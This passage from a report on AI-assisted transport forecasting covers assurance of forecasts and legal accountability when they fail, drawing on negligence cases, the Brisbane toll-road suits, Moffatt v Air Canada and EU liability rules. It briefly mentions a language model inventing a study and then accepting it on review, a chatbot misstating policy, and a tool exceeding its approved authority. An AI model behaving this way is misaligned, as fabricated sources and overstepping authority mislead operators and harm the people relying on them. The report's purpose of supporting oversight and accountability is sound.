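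The old population figure comes from a real census, so a search for the source will succeed. Its date shows that it is outdated. A sunset date would help if somebody set one, but a language model that reproduces the figure from its training data gives the analyst no reason to do so. The assurer could require a date beside every input and reject any number without one. Correcting the population would raise this forecast, so a reviewer who looks only for optimism might leave the old figure in place.

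Correct inputs don't guarantee a good forecast. The National Academies reran forecasts for several road projects, replacing inputs such as population, jobs and fuel prices with the actual values. For the Cynthiana Bypass in Kentucky, actual traffic was 27% below the original forecast but only 8% below the corrected one, mainly because the forecasters had expected too much traffic from outside the area. For the Indian Street Bridge in Florida, the gap shrank only from 60% to 56%, and the researchers couldn't explain the rest. An assurer who made sure every input to the bridge forecast was right, but checked nothing else, would still have approved a number more than twice the actual traffic.

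The housing assumption is the hardest of the three to stop because nobody knows yet how many homes developers will build, so nobody can show that it is false. It may also have come from the council, which wants both the homes and the tram. The assurer can ask what happens to the forecast if developers finish only 2,000 homes, and the approver can refuse to sign until the report includes the answer. But the Aqua Book requires only that the assurer be independent of the analyst. If the approver also wants the tram, the log will record who made the assumption, but nobody will have challenged it.

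A reference class gives the assurer an argument that doesn't depend on the details of the housing plan. Flyvbjerg and colleagues would also have the forecast independently reviewed and the reviews published. They would stop national governments from offering grants that a city can spend only on rail, because a city that would lose the money by choosing buses has a reason to exaggerate.

Language models give consultants another way to reach a convenient answer. Rerunning a conventional travel model takes time and money, but a consultant can ask a language model for a forecast 20 times in an afternoon, changing the wording slightly each time. Suppose the answers are right on average and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%. The highest of the 20 will then be about 19% too high on average. A consultant who keeps only that answer is selecting among forecasts as the ministry selected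 among tram lines, but within a single study. Each answer may look reasonable by itself, so the assurer needs a log of every run, including discarded ones, to detect the selection.

The assurer also shouldn't rely on the same language model to review the draft, because whatever led the model to invent the study may also lead it to accept the study as real. Similarly, two flood tools can both be wrong if they use the same broken gauge.

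### Keeping the forecast until the line opens

For NCHRP Report 934, old forecasts were harder to find than to analyse. Few agencies had kept theirs, and those that had often had not recorded the method. Several US agencies have since begun to archive forecasts routinely, and the National Academies' database includes thousands of projects that had not opened when the research ended.

Those projects could provide a test that language models have not yet had. A developer could use a language model to forecast traffic on the roads that have not opened, then compare its forecasts with the conventional ones as each road opens.

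An authority can start with its own projects. For the tram line, it would need to keep the forecast that councillors saw, the range around it, the data and assumptions logs, the version of the language model and the record of every run. The supplier will probably have withdrawn that model long before 2036, and the analyst may have changed jobs, so the authority cannot rely on either to reconstruct the forecast.

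## Who answers when a forecast was wrong

If the tram line opens in 2036 and carries half the passengers in the forecast, councillors may ask who decided to build it, who must pay for the loss, and who can explain where the number came from. Each question can have a different answer, though people often use "accountability" to cover all three.

### Responsibility, liability and answerability

Responsibility for a decision belongs to whoever had the task and the authority to make it. Legal liability is a duty to compensate someone for harm or, in criminal law, to accept punishment. Answerability is the ability to explain what one relied on and why. For example, a night controller may be responsible for the decision to keep an underpass open, while the road authority is liable to a driver whose car floods, and only the supplier can explain why the tool forecast a dry road.

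| | Responsibility | Liability | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport operator | Choosing the tool, the staffing and the rules for its use | Usually pays, for its own fault and its employees' | Approval documents, test results and logs |
| Individual who decided | Following or overriding the forecast | Seldom pays, but may face discipline, loss of a licence or prosecution | What the person saw, checked and concluded |
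| Supplier | Design, stated limits and updates | To the operator under the contract; to injured people under product liability law | How the tool works and why it failed |

In common-law countries, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work even if its managers did nothing wrong. An injured person normally sues the employer, which has more money and insurance than the employee.

A contract can move losses between the operator and the supplier. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at the annual fee of £50,000, and a flood that the forecast missed costs the operator £2 million, the operator bears at least £1.95 million. The cap doesn't reduce what the operator owes an injured passenger.

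### Negligence

A person who sues for negligence must normally show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable operator would have, and so caused the harm. A wrong forecast doesn't prove any of this by itself, because a court considers what was reasonable on the information available at the time.

The American judge Learned Hand put the standard of care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

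burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss.

The same comparison justified the speed restriction at Alder Bridge. Courts rarely calculate it, partly because nobody knows the probability. A forecasting tool supplies one, so a railway that ran trains at full speed while its screen showed a 27% chance of flooding could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for coal barges lost in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed broadcasts that warned of the storm. Most tug owners didn't supply receivers either, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. An operator could therefore be negligent for ignoring a reliable AI-generated forecast as well as for trusting a bad one. The broadcasts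 came from an established weather service, however, so the argument would be much weaker for a language model without a track record.

For liability, the carelessness must also have caused the harm. If a controller failed to check the age of a gauge reading, but the reading was current and supported the all-clear, checking would not have prevented the harm.

### The Australian toll-road suits

Traffic forecasts for two toll roads in Brisbane led to very large legal claims. RiverCity Motorway raised money from the public in 2006 to build one of them, the Clem7 tunnel, and its offer document included forecasts by the engineering firm AECOM. The tunnel has carried less than a quarter of the forecast traffic on average, according to *Settlement of the Rivercity class action* by Maurice Blackburn, the investors' lawyers.

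In the Federal Court of Australia case *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016), the investors mainly alleged that AECOM had no reasonable grounds for its forecasts. Australian law treats a statement about the future as misleading if the person making it lacked reasonable grounds for it. An honest belief in the forecast is therefore no defence, but a forecast made on reasonable grounds isn't misleading just because it turns out wrong.

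The investors also alleged that AECOM had failed to disclose material information. AECOM's full report contained a "base" forecast for shareholders and a more cautious "bank" forecast for lenders, but the offer document included only the base forecast. A consultant who asks a language model for 20 forecasts and shows the client only one would invite a similar complaint.

AECOM claimed contributions from ten other parties, including an economic research institute, a bank, builders and a law firm. The dispute was settled for A$121 million about three months before the trial was due to start, and A$19.2 million of that went to the investors' legal costs. AECOM separately paid A$280 million to creditors, according to InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road*.

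Brisbane's Airport Link road went into receivership seven months after it opened, with traffic reportedly two-thirds below the consultancy Arup's forecast, as TransportXtra's *Arup settles Oz toll road lawsuit* (2017) records. The receivers sued Arup for A$2.2 billion. Arup settled after its former lead forecaster made damaging admissions in court about the traffic models, according to Global Construction Review's *Arup settles Australian lawsuit over “utterly absurd” traffic forecasts*. The parties didn't disclose the settlement sum, but press reports put it above A$100 million.

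These cases show that a forecaster can face ruinous claims when investors rely on its numbers, but no court ruled on whether the forecasts were negligent or misleading. The Clem7 investors settled "on a 'no admissions' basis", and the judge decided only that the terms were fair. The investors relied on a law about offer documents, which wouldn't help a council that commissioned a tram study for its own use. The council would depend mainly on its contract with the consultants.

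"Reasonable grounds" is still a useful test for an AI-generated planning forecast. To meet it, a consultant would need evidence that the method works for this type of project, and that evidence is still missing for language models that forecast ridership.

### An airline and its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy excluded applications after travel.

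In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated wrong information from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that the airline gave it negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

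The correct policy was on another page, which the chatbot had linked to. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The airline also weakened its case by producing so little evidence. It relied on its contract terms without supplying them, and told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. When it disputed the fare without offering another figure, Rivers assumed that any evidence the airline had would not have helped its case. Moffatt, by contrast, had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

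The *Moffatt* decision doesn't bind other courts. In an email to fellow legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. The case also concerned an existing policy that anyone at the airline could have looked up. A station assistant that presents a cancelled train as running makes the same kind of error. A forecast that a train will arrive at 17:42 is different, because it may have been reasonable even if the train arrives at 18:10.

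*Moffatt* does not suggest that a dispatcher may rely on a chatbot as a customer can. Customers have no duty to check an airline's information, but checking forecasts is part of a dispatcher's job.

### The EU's revised product liability rules

Under product liability law, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends these rules to software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December. Older products stay under the previous rules.

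Each member state has to put the directive into national law, and many are late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties, so an injured person in a country without a new law may have to rely on the old one. Courts must interpret that old law in line with the directive as far as possible.

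AI systems count as products even if customers only reach them online, according to the preamble to the EU's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024, pre-publication text). But information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes.

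A wrong forecast could be classed as information or as a software defect. A weather bulletin drafted with AI and sent by email is probably information. If a flood tool gives an all-clear because its software doesn't account for a broken gauge, the software is arguably defective. A false sentence from a language model is harder to classify, since the supplier can call it information and the injured person can call it a malfunction. The preamble somewhat supports the injured person, because it treats live traffic data in a navigation system as a component of the product if the data are within the manufacturer's control.

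The directive covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so a railway cannot recover damages for its own flooded equipment. A passenger who misses a flight because of a wrong arrival forecast cannot claim either, because the loss is only financial.

Several provisions matter for forecasting tools:

- A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a railway can be liable for a flood tool it built itself.
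- When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts towards a finding that it is defective.
- If a defendant doesn't disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective, unless the defendant proves otherwise.
- A manufacturer that still controls its software can't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

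A supplier can't reduce what it owes an injured person by pointing to somebody else's mistake. If a defective tool gives an all-clear and a careless controller accepts it, the supplier remains liable for the full damage, although it may recover part of the compensation from the railway under national law. The supplier could still argue that the tool wasn't defective, because the instructions required a check that would have exposed the error.

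### The withdrawn AI liability directive

Product liability law mainly covers those who make or import a tool. An injured driver generally has to prove fault under national law to claim compensation from a road authority that bought a tool and used it carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a fault had caused the harm, and order AI providers to produce evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

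The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025. A year later, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law, while centre-right members argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Commission's representative, Jozef Síkela, defended the withdrawal, blaming "a big reluctance" among national governments and pointing to the AI Act and the product liability directive (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

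Critics reply that fines under the AI Act don't compensate victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation. In transport, this difficulty affects passengers least, because many countries already make carriers liable for injuries without proof of negligence. It is a bigger problem for a driver caught in a flooded underpass, who has no contract with the road authority and can't see the information the controller had.

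### When the nearest employee takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for failures of automated systems tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions for which they had little practice.

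A company can contribute to a fatal crash while only the driver is held criminally liable, as happened in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of its drivers. Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver, who had a duty to watch the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

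Some evidence supports the opposing view, that people take more care when they know a decision is theirs. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students using an automated aid made fewer errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

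Both sides can be right because they concern different moments. Naming a decision-maker beforehand may improve the checks that person is able to make. If an error occurs that nobody could have seen, punishing them for it brings no improvement and may teach colleagues to hide mistakes. The EDPS warns organisations against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability for the system.

Before an employer can fairly blame a reviewer, it must have supplied what the job requires, including enough time, the age and source of the data, training on the tool's known failures, and freedom to disagree with the tool. It can then ask whether a competent colleague with the same screen and the same few minutes would have done better, which safety specialists call the substitution test. Testing controllers with planted errors makes the answer less speculative. If controllers catch 30 of 40 planted errors,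 a controller who misses one has made a mistake that colleagues make a quarter of the time, and the employer has more reason to change the working arrangement than to blame the controller.

### What a usable record contains

The substitution test depends on knowing what the controller saw. A record for Alder Bridge might look like this:

| Item | Example | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Flood model 4.2; language model as updated on 12 November | Whether an update changed the tool |
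| Data time stamp | Gauge 05:15, radar 05:20 | Whether the information was stale |
| Prompt | "Will Alder Bridge flood before noon?", with the documents retrieved | Whether the question fitted the decision |
| Output | The full answer, as displayed at 05:30 | What the controller actually read |
| Check made | Radar compared; camera viewed at 05:32 | Whether anyone reviewed the forecast |
| Decision | Normal speed from 05:35, with the controller's name | Who decided, and when |
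| Reason | "Gauge current, radar dry, track clear" | Whether the decision made sense at the time |

The operator has to store the actual output, because a language model may produce a different output from the same prompt the next day. The controller should write down the reason before the outcome is known, since after a flood people can easily remember doubts that nobody had before it.

The record could also state what the tool had permission to do, so that an investigator would see if a tool approved only to inform had begun to set speed limits. In their survey, Li and colleagues record a system's authority to act separately from how thoroughly researchers have tested it. For incident response, they call for explicit approval by the person in charge.

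### Logs and incident reports

Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 26* of the AI Act, which predates the July 2026 amendment. These logs may contain the version, inputs and output, but they won't normally record whether the controller looked at a camera or why they accepted the forecast.

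Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the product liability directive, an injured person has three years to start proceedings after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation generally expires after ten years. A railway that built its own flood tool and deleted its logs after six months could face a claim two years later with no logs to show that the tool had worked properly.

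The AI Act and transport law also require reports of different events:

| Rules | What triggers a report | Who reports, and when |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The deployer immediately tells the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities |
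| EU civil aviation (Regulation 376/2014) | An event that may pose a significant risk to safety, even if it harms nobody | Staff report within 72 hours; their organisation then has 72 hours to tell the authority |
| EU railways (Directive 2016/798) | A serious accident, or an incident that could have become one in slightly different conditions | The train company or infrastructure manager immediately tells the national investigators |

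Suppose a tool gives a false all-clear, but a train driver sees the floodwater and stops in time. Nobody is hurt, so this probably isn't a serious incident under the AI Act, though it could still be reportable under the railway rules. Near misses like this let people learn about a tool's failures without anyone being hurt, but the AI Act's definition would leave out most of them.

The AI Act has the advantage that the provider hears about the failure and can correct the tool for other customers. The Act's deployer duties don't apply directly to railways or airlines, but a railway could agree in its contract to report failures to the supplier and ask the supplier to report failures found elsewhere.

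Aviation law also bars employers from penalising staff on the basis of their reports, except in cases of wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. Without similar protection, a controller who accepted a bad forecast has good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Following a wrong forecast after a proper review

Suppose the controller at Alder Bridge makes the checks in the record above and lets trains run at normal speed. A storm then forms upstream, the line floods at 09:00, and a passenger breaks an arm when a train hits debris. In the invented figures used earlier, flooding follows 0.2% of all-clears even when the data are current, so a careful controller who works enough mornings will have one like this.

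The controller was responsible for the decision but wasn't careless, so there are no grounds for discipline. The railway was responsible for choosing a tool that misses one flood in ten, and the passenger's lawyer might ask why the bridge had no water sensor.

The passenger may not need to prove negligence, because EU rules on rail passengers' rights make the train company liable for injuries in accidents arising from the operation of the railway. One exception covers outside events that the company couldn't have avoided despite taking the care the situation required. A sudden flood might qualify, and the controller's record would be important evidence of that care. The supplier's liability is less clear. The tool failed at its main purpose, but a supplier that had disclosed the miss rate could argue that nobody was entitled to expect a perfect warning.

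### Overriding a correct forecast

Suppose the tool raises an alarm, but the controller sees dry track on the camera and keeps trains at full speed, and the line then floods. The chance of flooding after an alarm was 27%. If the camera reveals half of all floods in time and never raises a false alarm, seeing dry track lowers that chance to 9 in 58, or about 16%. That is still well above the 1% threshold for slowing trains, so the override was a poor decision. It would have been equally poor on the 49 of those 58 mornings when the track stayed dry, though nobody would have questioned it then.

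Much of the responsibility could still lie with the railway. If it never told controllers what an alarm meant, or criticised them for every unnecessary delay, it encouraged the override. Overriding the alarm could also be reasonable if the controller had better evidence, such as a report from an engineer at the bridge that debris had jammed the gauge and the river was low. This would be true even if a later storm flooded the line that morning.

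A controller can also be too cautious and override a correct forecast, for example by slowing trains despite an all-clear. This delays passengers but injures nobody, so it seldom leads to a negligence claim.

The EDPS points out that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. A controller who follows a wrong forecast can blame the tool, but has no such excuse after overriding a correct one. If managers investigate only the overrides that went badly, staff will learn to follow the forecasts. A fairer method is to give the reviewing manager the record without the outcome, mixed with records from days when nothing happened.
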